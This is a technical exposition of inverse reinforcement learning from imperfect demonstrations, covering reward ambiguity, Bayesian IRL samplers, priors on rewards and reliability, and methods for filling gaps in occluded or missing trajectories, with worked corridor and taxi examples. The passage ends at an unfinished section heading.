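# Learning reward functions from partial, suboptimal or disjoint demonstrations

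## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and how demonstrations fall short

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. IRL represents those wants as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given this function and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000, and researchers have since applied it to taxi routes, helicopter flight and the footsteps of four-legged robots.

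The problem also matters for AI safety. Nobody has managed to write human values down as a rule that a machine could follow, but people act on their values every day. Value learning is the proposal that an AI system should learn what people value from evidence such as their behaviour. The early algorithms assumed optimal behaviour, and some of them needed a complete record of it. But people make mistakes, observers see them only part of the time, and one person rarely performs the whole of a task. Mathematics can help answer how much a learner can still recover from such evidence and what happens when it acts on a wrong guess. A very small example illustrates much of that mathematics.

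### Five rooms and a new door

Five rooms are in a row, and a person starts in room 1. At every step she goes left or right. If she goes left in room 1 or right in room 5, she walks into a wall and stays put. She goes right at every step, so she reaches room 5 and stays there.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual way to describe such a situation. It consists of states (the rooms), actions (left and right), transition probabilities (where each action leads, which is certain in this corridor), a reward function R that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and the regret of any other policy is how far its expected return falls below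 that.

If γ is 0.9 and the person wants to be in room 5, the last room, she gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends there. Walking right gets her there on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29, and no policy does better. Walking right is also optimal if she doesn't care about room 5 but dislikes going left, with a reward of −1 for each step left and 0 otherwise. It then earns 0, the highest possible return. If she wants nothing at all, every policy earns 0, so walking right is as good as any other.

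Now a builder adds a door in the left wall of room 1 and a passage from it to room 5. Going left from room 1 takes her to the last room in one step.

| What she wants | Return from walking right | Return from taking the door, then staying |
|---|---|---|
| The last room | 7.29 | 10 |
| Not to go left | 0 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

A helper should send her through the door if it believes she wants the last room, but not if it believes she dislikes going left. If the first belief is true and the helper acts on the second, the regret is 2.71. Watching her for longer in the old corridor would not have shown which belief is true, because both rewards make the same walk optimal there. This is reward ambiguity, in which several reward functions fit the same behaviour no matter how much of it the observer collects.

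### The set of rewards that fit

One response is to infer a set of reward functions instead of a single one. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) define the feasible reward set for an optimal demonstrator as all reward functions under which the demonstrator's policy earns the highest achievable return. The true reward is in this set, but the behaviour alone gives no reason to prefer one member to another.

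*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how to generate all the members for tasks of fixed length. With a discount factor, the recipe reads

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − A(s, a).

The value of being in each state, V(s), can be any number, and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The penalty A(s, a) is zero for actions the person takes and zero or more for actions she never takes. Each of the infinitely many possible choices of V and A gives a reward that makes her policy optimal. In the corridor, every V and every A is zero under "wants nothing". Under "dislikes going left", every V is still zero, but the penalty for left is 1. Under "wants the last room", the five rooms have values 7.29, 8.1, 9, 10 and 10, with penalties to match.

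Some of this freedom is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fixes the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. This also excludes the all-zero reward, but it still allows a reward that is equal for every state and action, which would leave a person just as indifferent.

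*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. Two of its three algorithms require the entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every state. The third, which Ng and Russell called more realistic, works from a finite set of observed trajectories. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a test for whether a reward that depends only on the state fits the behaviour. The chosen action must lead, on average, to a next state worth at least as much as the one any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test because all actions tie. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it with heuristics that prefer rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

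In his lecture notes, Martin describes the first such heuristic as maximising the difference between the best action and the second best. In the corridor, if rewards are restricted to the range from −1 to 1 and the differences are summed over the five rooms, this heuristic selects a reward of 1 in room 5 and −1 in each of the others. That reward implies that the person strongly dislikes rooms 1 to 4, but the implication comes from the tie-breaking rule and not from anything in her walk.

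### Allowing for mistakes

Optimality is also a brittle assumption. If the person once steps back from room 4 to room 3, "wants the last room" drops out of the feasible set altogether, since no optimal policy for that reward ever does so. A learner that expects mistakes needs a behavioural model, an assumed link between a person's reward and her actions. The most common one is noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality:

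P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The person is exponentially more likely to choose better actions, and β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her behaviour approaches optimal. Bayesian methods combine this model of her choices with a prior, which assigns probabilities to candidate rewards before any demonstrations are seen.

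Mistakes are informative under this model. With β = 1 in the earlier corridor, a person who wants the last room goes right 67% of the time in room 1 and 87% of the time in room 4, where a wrong turn loses her more reward. If she dislikes going left, she goes right 73% of the time in every room. If she wants nothing, she goes right half the time. An observer with enough data can tell these cases apart, which would be impossible if she behaved perfectly.

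*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with β known and unlimited data, a noisily rational policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving, adjusted for discounting. The other redistributes reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the expected reward. An optimal policy leaves the reward more ambiguous than a noisily rational one does.

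The gain depends on people making errors in the way the formula describes, and Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational. If β is unknown, demonstrations can't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling the rewards and halving β predicts identical behaviour. Systematic errors add further ambiguity, since a person who makes them could take the same actions while wanting quite different things.

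### Maximum entropy

Another way to allow for mistakes works with whole paths instead of single actions. It assumes that a path's reward is a weighted sum of features, which are countable properties such as the number of steps that end in room 5 or the number of left turns. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had shown that if a learner's average feature counts match the demonstrator's, its expected return matches too, whatever the true weights are. Their learner could therefore perform about as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward.

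Many different patterns of behaviour give the same averages, however. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them by taking the probability distribution over paths with the highest entropy, the one that matches the observed averages while assuming as little else as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, it has the form

P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path)),

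where f(path) lists the feature counts and θ the reward weights. The algorithm guesses θ, computes the average features that the guess implies, and compares them with the demonstrations. If the real walkers spend more time in room 5 than the model predicts, the weight on room 5 goes up. The process repeats until the averages agree.

This is close to noisy rationality but not the same. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the exponential formula at each junction gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each, although the driver has no reason to favour the separate route. The method needs a correction when actions have random outcomes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022)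 explains that maximising plain entropy would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky results, so later versions count only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in twelve weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by road type, speed, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips not used for training, the model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver drove. The figure was 77.3% for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The improvement in prediction is small, and because nobody knew the drivers' true reward, the experiment could not check whether the learned weights were right.

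### Partial, suboptimal and disjoint demonstrations

The taxi records were far from the complete and optimal policy of the first formulation. The GPS data were sparse, and the researchers had to fit them to the road map. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. The rest came from 25 people on different journeys, and the researchers modeled them all as sharing one reward. Data about people tend to have defects like these, and it helps to distinguish them.

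A demonstration is partial if some of its steps are missing or if it leaves some states and actions unseen. For example, dashboard camera footage of a commute is partial if the camera cuts out in tunnels. It is also partial if the camera never fails but the driver never takes the ring road, because the footage then gives little evidence of what she thinks of that road.

A demonstration is suboptimal if it earns less than the best achievable return under the demonstrator's own reward. For example, a driver who wants to get home quickly might miss her exit and double back. A driver who takes the slow coast road because she likes the sea has made no mistake, though an observer who assumes she wants speed will record one. Lazzati and colleagues extend the feasible reward set to suboptimal demonstrations by admitting every reward under which the demonstrator's regret lies within a known range.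 If that range starts at zero, the new set contains the whole of the old one, so allowing for error in this way never reduces the ambiguity and will usually add to it.

"Disjoint" has no fixed technical meaning in the field. It can describe separate observations that do not join into one trajectory, or demonstrators who cover different parts of a task. Suppose one baker films herself kneading dough and a colleague films the oven on another day. Neither clip shows the whole process of making bread, but together they may contain most of what a learner needs.

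### Why infer a reward at all

Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide imitation learning into behavioural cloning, which reproduces the demonstrated behaviour directly, and IRL, which looks for the objective behind it. Cloning is the simpler approach. Brown's lecture slides, *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, associate cloning with the question "How?" and IRL with "Why?".

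One reason to infer why someone acts, rather than only copy her actions, is that the inferred reward can guide behavior in new situations. A clone of the corridor walker keeps walking right after the builder has put in the door, while a learner that has correctly inferred her interest in room 5 uses the door. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that learned a reward for foot placement from expert demonstrations, which let its planning carry over to different terrain. A learner that infers the reward may also do better than its teacher. If someone turns the wrong way one time in four, her clone will too, whereas a learner that attributes those turns to noise can leave them out. Both advantages matter for value learning, since people want help in unfamiliar situations and would like that help to be free of their own mistakes.

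The same freedom means that a wrong inference can lead to a large loss. Suppose the walker dislikes going left, but the learner has concluded that she wants the last room. It takes her through the door, for a return of −1, where a clone would have received 0. The −1 is arbitrary. If her behaviour is optimal, it fits a dislike of 100 as well as a dislike of 1, so the evidence puts no limit on the loss.

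Demonstrations also provide the least information about the reward in new situations. In the old corridor, going left from room 1 could never end in room 5, so no observation showed how she would feel about that step. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the reward may depend on where an action leads, a learned reward can take any value for actions whose outcomes have changed, even with unlimited data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly finds that none of the standard behavioural models guarantees the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities or the discount factor change.

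Watching people in more than one environment helps narrow down their reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that a few environments are enough if the experimenter can choose them freely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments can be enough for a demonstrator who mixes actions at random in a known way. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies which environments to use in the more realistic case where demonstrations are costly and only certain environments are available.

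A reward that fits the experts only approximately may not transfer to a new environment, even if it was learned from two environments that together would identify the real reward exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a case in which the experts in both environments are nearly optimal under the learned reward, but a policy trained on it in a third environment performs very badly under the experts' real reward.

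## Bayesian inference from scattered actions of a fallible expert

An observer who sees only some of an expert's actions, and expects a few of them to be mistakes, can rarely identify a single reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) assign a probability to every candidate reward. Their method takes a list of observed states with the expert's action in each, the transition probabilities, and a prior over rewards. It then computes a posterior, the probability of each candidate reward given the observed behaviour. The expert can make mistakes, and the observer doesn't have to know what she would do in every state.

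### From actions to a posterior

Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

P(R | O) ∝ P(O | R) P(R).

P(R) is the prior probability of reward R. P(O | R), the likelihood, is the probability that an expert with that reward would produce the observations O. Ramachandran and Amir use noisy rationality for the likelihood, so an expert in state s takes action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a, R)) / Z(s, R).

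Q*(s, a, R) is the corridor's Q(s, a) computed for reward R, and α measures reliability, as β did there. Z(s, R) adds up exp(α Q*(s, b, R)) over every available action b, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Multiplying over k observations gives

P(R | O) ∝ P(R) · exp(α [Q*(s₁, a₁, R) + … + Q*(sₖ, aₖ, R)]) / [Z(s₁, R) ⋯ Z(sₖ, R)].

A reward function gains probability if the expert's actions were good under it compared with the actions she didn't take. This comparison comes from the normalizer Z, which Ramachandran and Amir treat as a constant even though it depends on R. If Z did not vary with R, the reward function that assigns the maximum reward to every state would always have the highest likelihood, whatever the expert did, because it makes every Q* as large as possible. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) writes out the sum over actions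 in full, and later versions of the method do the same.

### Why the observations can be scattered

Each factor refers to one state and one action, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the observer doesn't need to know what the expert did just before or after. If a camera records the corridor walker going right in room 4 on Monday and in room 2 on Thursday, each sighting supplies a factor. Once she has chosen an action, her chance of getting from one room to the next is the same under every candidate reward, so it cancels out of the posterior. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same property to combine demonstrations from different environments.

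A single action is also evidence about places where nobody saw the expert. Q* includes the rewards that follow the action, so going right in room 2 is some evidence that she values room 5. But the observer needs a complete map to infer this, because computing Q* means planning through rooms the camera never covered.

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise her reward and that her policy is stationary, meaning that it doesn't change with time or with what she has done and seen before. The first assumption rules out exploration, such as a tourist turning down a street to find out what is there. Her turn would be treated as evidence that she likes the street. The second rules out an expert who is still learning, gets tired or changes her mind. It also rules out a shopper who turns left at a crossroads if she still needs bread and right if she has it, unless the state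 includes whether she has bread. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the method to rewards that depend on history.

The multiplication is justified only if the expert's policy is stationary and she makes her mistakes independently. If she misread a map once and has taken the same wrong turn every day since, a week of observations contains one mistake, but the formula counts it as seven separate pieces of evidence.

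### Left, left, right

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between left and right, and an observer considers two possible rewards. Under the "left" reward, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0. Under the "right" reward, the values are reversed. The observer sees the person go left, left, then right.

The preferred action has probability e^α / (e^α + 1) and the other has probability 1 / (e^α + 1). The likelihood of the three choices, two left and one right, is e^(2α) / (e^α + 1)³ under the "left" reward and e^α / (e^α + 1)³ under the "right" reward. The evidence therefore favours "left" by a factor of e^α, the same as a single left choice would, because the right choice cancels one of the left choices.

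| Reliability α | Prior probability of "left" | Posterior probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.5 | over 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

The same three choices leave the observer nearly certain, fairly confident or slightly inclined the other way, depending on two numbers the observer set in advance. The near-certainty at α = 10 is also suspect. A person that reliable would pick the worse action about once in 22,000 choices, so a mistake among the first three ought to cast doubt on α. The posterior doesn't reflect that doubt because it only compares the two rewards, and the "right" reward would require two such mistakes instead of one.

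Now suppose that she prefers right but has a habit that makes her go left 8 times in 10. Ten typical choices contain six more lefts than rights, so the evidence favours the wrong reward, "left", by a factor of e^(6α). At α = 2 the odds are more than 160,000 to 1, and further observation increases them. Inferring α from the same choices would not help. A person who prefers left with α = 1.39 goes left 80% of the time, so the wrong reward fits perfectly. The right reward would need α = −1.39, which the model excludes by assuming that better actions are more likely.

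### What each prior assumes

The prior alone decides between rewards that predict the same behaviour, so it matters what each prior assumes.

The uniform prior treats every value between −Rmax and Rmax as equally likely in each state, where Rmax is the largest reward the observer considers possible. Ramachandran and Amir recommend it to an observer who knows nothing else. For problems in which most states have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian or a Laplacian prior, both of which peak at zero. The Laplacian has a sharper peak and thicker tails, so it suits problems with a few large rewards and many close to zero.

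They propose a Beta prior for planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. This prior puts most of its probability near the two ends of the reward range. But the version they give is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones. An observer who expects only a few goals would need one weighted toward low rewards.

All these priors treat each state separately. The Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, links neighbouring states:

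P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)).

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all states. With a negative J, neighbours tend to have similar rewards, and H shifts the rewards up or down overall. Ramachandran and Amir designed this prior for adventure games, in which a state lists facts such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. Neighbouring states differ in one such fact. For instance, once the player has the treasure, it hardly matters whether the door is locked.

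Earlier algorithms also contain implicit priors. Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's original algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The logarithm of that prior is a penalty on the total size of the rewards, which Ng and Russell had included to favour simple solutions. Choi and Kim extend the idea to several other algorithms. In their account, maximum entropy IRL also finds a most probable reward, with a uniform prior and a likelihood defined over whole paths.

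### The PolicyWalk sampler

With a thousand states, a candidate reward is a list of a thousand numbers, and no simple formula gives the average over all such lists. Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with a random walk that spends more time at more probable rewards. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward vectors as follows:

1. Pick a random reward vector on the grid and compute its optimal policy.
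2. Pick one of its neighbours on the grid at random.
3. Calculate what the current policy would earn under the neighbour's rewards.
4. If another action would now do better in some state, update the policy.
5. Compare the posterior probabilities of the two vectors. Move to the neighbour if it is at least as probable. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio, so a neighbour half as probable gets accepted half the time.
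6. Go back to step 2.

The average of the visited vectors approximates the posterior mean. The walk uses only ratios of posterior probabilities, so it does not require computing the constant that makes them sum to one. Step 3 takes little computation because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards. Step 4 usually takes little computation too, because a small change in the rewards tends to change the optimal policy only slightly.

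Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs to converge grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They call this harmless because scaling the rewards back up afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But with the same α, smaller rewards also make each observed action weaker evidence. Raising α to compensate makes the bound in the proof exponential, so the guarantee doesn't cover large problems with strong evidence.

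In practice the planning is the bottleneck. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the sampler may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. Their own sampler, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values first and derives the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Going in this direction takes a little arithmetic and no planning. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep this reversal but replace the random walk with an approximate distribution that a neural network learns. They trained it on raw pixels from Atari games, which they describe as a first for Bayesian IRL.

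Faster approximations can give wrong estimates of how uncertain the observer should be. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the uncertainty estimates from an earlier approximate method unreliable for choosing which demonstration to request next. It used PolicyWalk in one of its environments and ValueWalk in another.

### Choosing one policy

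A learner must eventually act, and a posterior contains many rewards that call for different actions. Ramachandran and Amir show that the learner can average the rewards and follow the optimal policy for the average. For any fixed policy π, the vector of values is

V^π(R) = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ R,

where I is the identity matrix and T^π holds the transition probabilities under π. This is linear in R, so a policy's average value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. The policy that is best for the average reward therefore has the highest expected value in every state. It also has the lowest expected loss, because the loss is the best achievable value minus the policy's own, and the best achievable value doesn't depend on which policy the learner picks. The theorem claims this for a whole family of ways to combine the losses in different states, but the proof only establishes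 it for their sum.

In the corridor example, sending the walker through the door gains 2.71 if she wants the last room and loses 1 if she dislikes going left. If these are the only candidate rewards, a helper that uses the average reward chooses the door whenever the first has a probability above 0.27. A helper that acts on the most probable reward waits until that probability passes 0.5. Averaging takes the stakes into account, but their size depends on the prior. If the loss were 100 instead of 1, the threshold for averaging would rise to about 0.97. A designer who worries more about rare large losses than about the average would want a risk-averse rule.

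Choi and Kim argue for using the most probable reward instead of the average. In their example, five states form a chain. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost and 0 in between, so the first action is optimal everywhere. The observer sees this action once in each state and has to estimate the rewards at the two ends. Even with a prior centred on the true values, the optimal policy for the average reward takes the wrong action in the leftmost state, contradicting what the observer saw. The most probable reward leads to the correct action in every state.

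This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the average loss over everything the observer still considers possible. Choi and Kim's expert made no mistakes, but the model allows for mistakes, so rewards that conflict with her actions keep some probability and pull the average reward towards them. As *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains, a very high reliability parameter turns each choice into a strict constraint on the reward. Averaging rewards that all satisfy Choi and Kim's constraints gives a reward that also satisfies them, so the conflict disappears in that limit.

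Their larger tests used simulated gridworlds. With the correct Gaussian prior, the most probable reward led to better policies than the average one in all four settings where they could run both. With a uniform prior it did so in three of the four, and its weights were further from the true ones than the average's in all four. The correct prior mattered much more for recovering the reward than for acting on it. In the smallest setting, it cut the error in the most probable weights from 4.45 to 0.83, while the loss in value rose from 0.13 to 0.16.

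### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two imperfect experts. One learned by trial and error, using Q-learning, but they kept it from converging on the optimal policy. The other planned slightly too few steps ahead. They gave PolicyWalk the experts' trajectories and a uniform prior, which differed from the Gaussian that had produced the rewards.

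They compared their results with those of Ng and Russell's algorithm on two measures, the distance between the inferred and true rewards and the value that the learned policy lost under the true reward. Their graphs show substantial improvements on both. For a problem with 16 states, they also plotted samples from the posterior next to rewards that had led an expert to the same trajectory, and the two sets of points looked alike.

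The dungeons in the adventure games contained objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The Ising prior recovered rewards more accurately than the uniform and Gaussian priors did, which supports the idea that knowledge of a problem's structure can make up for missing evidence.

Both experts in these experiments were simulated and behaved almost optimally. Neither had a habit like that of the person who goes left against her own preference. The experiments therefore show that the method tolerates two kinds of mild error, but not how well it would handle human errors.

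### How far to trust the expert

Ramachandran and Amir fix α in advance. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, put a prior on α and infer it together with the reward. Choices alone can't separate α from the scale of the rewards, so they fix that scale with a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards are non-negative and sum to one.

They also offer an alternative, because they find the exponential formula "rather awkward and hard to justify". Here the observer states directly how close to optimal the expert is likely to be, for example that she probably loses less than 5% of the achievable value. The algorithm infers policies she might be following, calculates how much value each would lose under each candidate reward, and favours rewards under which the loss is plausible. This removes the need for a formula for individual mistakes, though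 the observer must still have a realistic estimate of the total value they lose.

Another option is to measure the person's reliability separately. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) does this by asking the person to pursue a goal that the observer already knows, then fitting the reliability parameter to what she does. The paper shows that overestimating reliability is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the person acts optimally, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever reliability is assumed, but if she makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed reliability rises.

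Ghosal and colleagues tested this on seven people who steered through a gridworld with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting the parameter gave better results than the default of 1 when people gave demonstrations. It made little difference when they only chose the better of two paths, a task at which they made few errors. In simulations, fitting also helped with some systematic biases but not with excessive optimism. For the person who goes against her preference 8 times in 10, calibration would lower the parameter to zero, provided that it can't go negative and that her habit persists during the test. The observer would then learn nothing from her choices, which is better than learning the opposite of what she wants.

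Deciding how much to trust the observations is harder when they come from several people. Ramachandran and Amir note that their method can combine evidence from multiple experts, but multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the experts all want the same thing. If half of a group prefers left and half prefers right, their choices cancel and the observer learns neither preference. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf give each demonstration its own reward function, drawn from a shared distribution that the algorithm also infers. In simulations with 20 tasks, this beat a model with one common reward function.

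In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) also infer how many different rewards a group holds. Their algorithm sorted 20 simulated demonstrations perfectly into two types, one that liked red objects and one that liked blue. With three types, it sorted only some of the demonstrations correctly because the types often behaved alike. Correct sorting did not guarantee correct rewards. They describe the recovered weights for the two types as accurate, but report an average error of 1.355 on a measure where 0 means the recovered and true weights point in the same direction and 1.41 means they are at right angles. A baseline that fitted a single reward to everyone had a lower error of 1.194.

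### What the expert believes about her environment

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood uses the true transition probabilities, which assumes that the observer and the expert both know them. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) doesn't require the observer to know them. An observer can also misread an expert who has false beliefs. Suppose the corridor walker keeps going right after the builder has put in the door. She may not have noticed it, but an observer who assumes that she knows about it will conclude that she doesn't much want the last room, or that she dislikes going left.

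*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) infers the reward and the expert's beliefs about the environment together. Either can explain the same action. A person may head for a place because she values it highly or because she is too optimistic about getting there. To limit this ambiguity, the method uses a prior that favours beliefs under which the transitions in the data were likely. A parameter λ sets the strength of this preference, and a high λ means that the observer expects the expert to understand her environment well.

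They tried three values of λ on a five-by-five grid in which the expert walks to the top right corner. With a λ of 0.001, the algorithm spread high rewards over squares far from the goal and inferred that the expert believed in impossible moves, such as moving diagonally towards the goal. With a λ of 0.5 or 10, the high rewards stayed near the goal and the impossible moves became rarer. In simulated robot control, their two algorithms outperformed the alternatives in six of nine settings.

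These experiments measure the learner's performance but include no experts with known false beliefs for it to recover. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of priors for biased human demonstrators to future work. Even with a very high λ, their present prior would not settle whether the walker knows that the door exists, because it scores beliefs about the transitions in the demonstrations and she has never gone through the door.

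## Demonstrations with missing steps and unvisited states

Bayesian IRL can use scattered observations of an expert, but the version described so far learns nothing from the gaps between them. Besides missed steps and unvisited states, a recording may lack information that the demonstrator acted on, such as a phone call warning her of a traffic jam. A second camera could capture the missed steps, but it wouldn't show the streets she never drives down or pick up the call.

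### Guards who walk out of sight

Kenneth Bogert and Prashant Doshi devised a task in which a robot must get past two patrolling robots. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran it in simulation. The learner watches from a fixed spot with a view of only part of the guards' hallway. It must then reach a goal without being seen by either guard, each of which can see three cells ahead. It infers the guards' rewards to predict where they will be, including where it can't see them, rather than to learn to patrol. The guards' true reward gave a weight of 0.57 to moving to a new cell and 0.43 to being in one of five regions.

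Occlusion means that the observer sees some states perfectly and others not at all. This is a problem for maximum entropy IRL, which relies on the demonstrators' average feature counts. If the guards spend half their time out of sight, the recorded counts for the hidden regions are zero, and the fitted reward will imply that the guards avoid those regions. The Bayesian method does not make this error because it uses only the actions the expert took in observed states.

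Bogert and Doshi's first remedy was to count features only in the visible states, in both the model and the recordings. This makes the two counts comparable, but it discards the information that a gap's length gives about the hidden steps. Suppose the corridor walker leaves room 2, passes out of view in rooms 3 and 4, and appears in room 5. If that takes three steps, she went right every time, but if it takes five, she turned back once.

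A later method fills in the hidden steps by expectation-maximisation, a general technique for estimating a model from incomplete data. The difficulty is that the learner needs the reward to guess the hidden steps and the hidden steps to estimate the reward. Bogert and Doshi (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, describe how the algorithm starts from random weights θ and alternates between two steps:

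1. In the expectation step, it considers every way Z of completing an observed trajectory Y. It averages the feature counts of the completed paths, weighting each by its probability under the current θ. The estimate for feature k is the average over all trajectories of Σ P(Z | Y; θ) fₖ(Y, Z), where the sum runs over Z and fₖ counts the feature along the whole path.
2. In the maximisation step, it treats these estimates as if they were real observations and runs maximum entropy IRL on them, which gives a new θ.

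The algorithm repeats these steps until the weights converge. They may converge to a local optimum, so the algorithm restarts several times from different random weights and keeps the result with the highest entropy.

Suppose a driver makes twelve trips, each by the coast road or the motorway, and the reward has a single weight θ for taking the coast road. The observer sees six coastal trips and two on the motorway, and the camera fails on the other four. At θ = 0 the model gives each road a probability of one half, so the expectation step counts two of the four missing trips as coastal. The coastal total is then eight out of twelve, so the maximisation step raises θ to 0.69. The next round counts 2.67 of the missing trips as coastal, and θ rises to 0.96. With further rounds, θ settles at 1.10, which gives the coast road a probability of three quarters.

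The share of coastal trips among the eight on camera is also three quarters, so filling in the other four added nothing. The technique helps when the visible steps before and after a gap limit what could have happened in between, as they did in the corridor.

Filling in hidden steps also takes time, and the robot in the patrol task has a deadline. In simulations by Arora and colleagues, the standard algorithm ran out of time in more than half of the runs when little of the route was visible, and in 10% when all of it was. With this algorithm, the robot reached its goal undetected in at most 40% of runs. An incremental version processes one trajectory at a time, starting from the weights it already has. It learned about as accurately and up to four times as fast, and the robot succeeded in about 65% of runs when the whole route was visible. Both versions fill in hidden steps, so the experiment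 doesn't test whether doing so works better than restricting the counts.

### Taxis that lose their signal

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, Mai, Low and colleagues (2019) compared filling in gaps in demonstrations with ignoring them. They took 1,832 taxi trips on a network of 7,288 road links and deleted a random stretch of links from the trips. They then learned a reward from what remained and scored it by the probability it gave to the complete trips.

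Their own method avoids listing the hidden routes. If the signal disappears on link u and returns on link v, the likelihood of the gap is the combined probability of all routes from u to v. Let π(s) be the combined probability of all routes from u to some link s. Then π(u) = 1, and for every other link

π(s) = Σ P(s | s′) π(s′),

where the sum runs over all links s′, and P(s | s′) is the probability, under the current reward, that a driver on s′ goes to s next. Suppose that 70% of drivers on u take a bridge and 30% a tunnel. Half of those on the bridge continue to v, as does everyone in the tunnel. The gap then has a likelihood of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. A computer can solve the equations for all links together, and one such system covers every gap on trips with the same destination. The computing time therefore hardly grows with the number of gaps.

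A similar system of equations speeds up learning from complete trips. Computing the likelihood and its gradient this way took 1.50 seconds, compared with 96.1 seconds for the usual iterative method. The two methods learned nearly the same reward.

When each link had less than a 40% chance of deletion, ignoring the gaps worked about as well as any other method. As that chance rose to 90%, the linear equations performed clearly better than the alternatives, and expectation-maximisation did worse than ignoring the gaps. To keep its running time reasonable, Mai and colleagues had limited expectation-maximisation to hidden routes of at most five or eight links, which misrepresents long gaps. The result applies only to this truncated version, but it shows that filling in missing steps badly can be worse than ignoring them. Random deletion is also an easier test than real signal loss, which recurs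 in the same tunnels and can hide the same choice on every trip.

### Cameras that misread what they see

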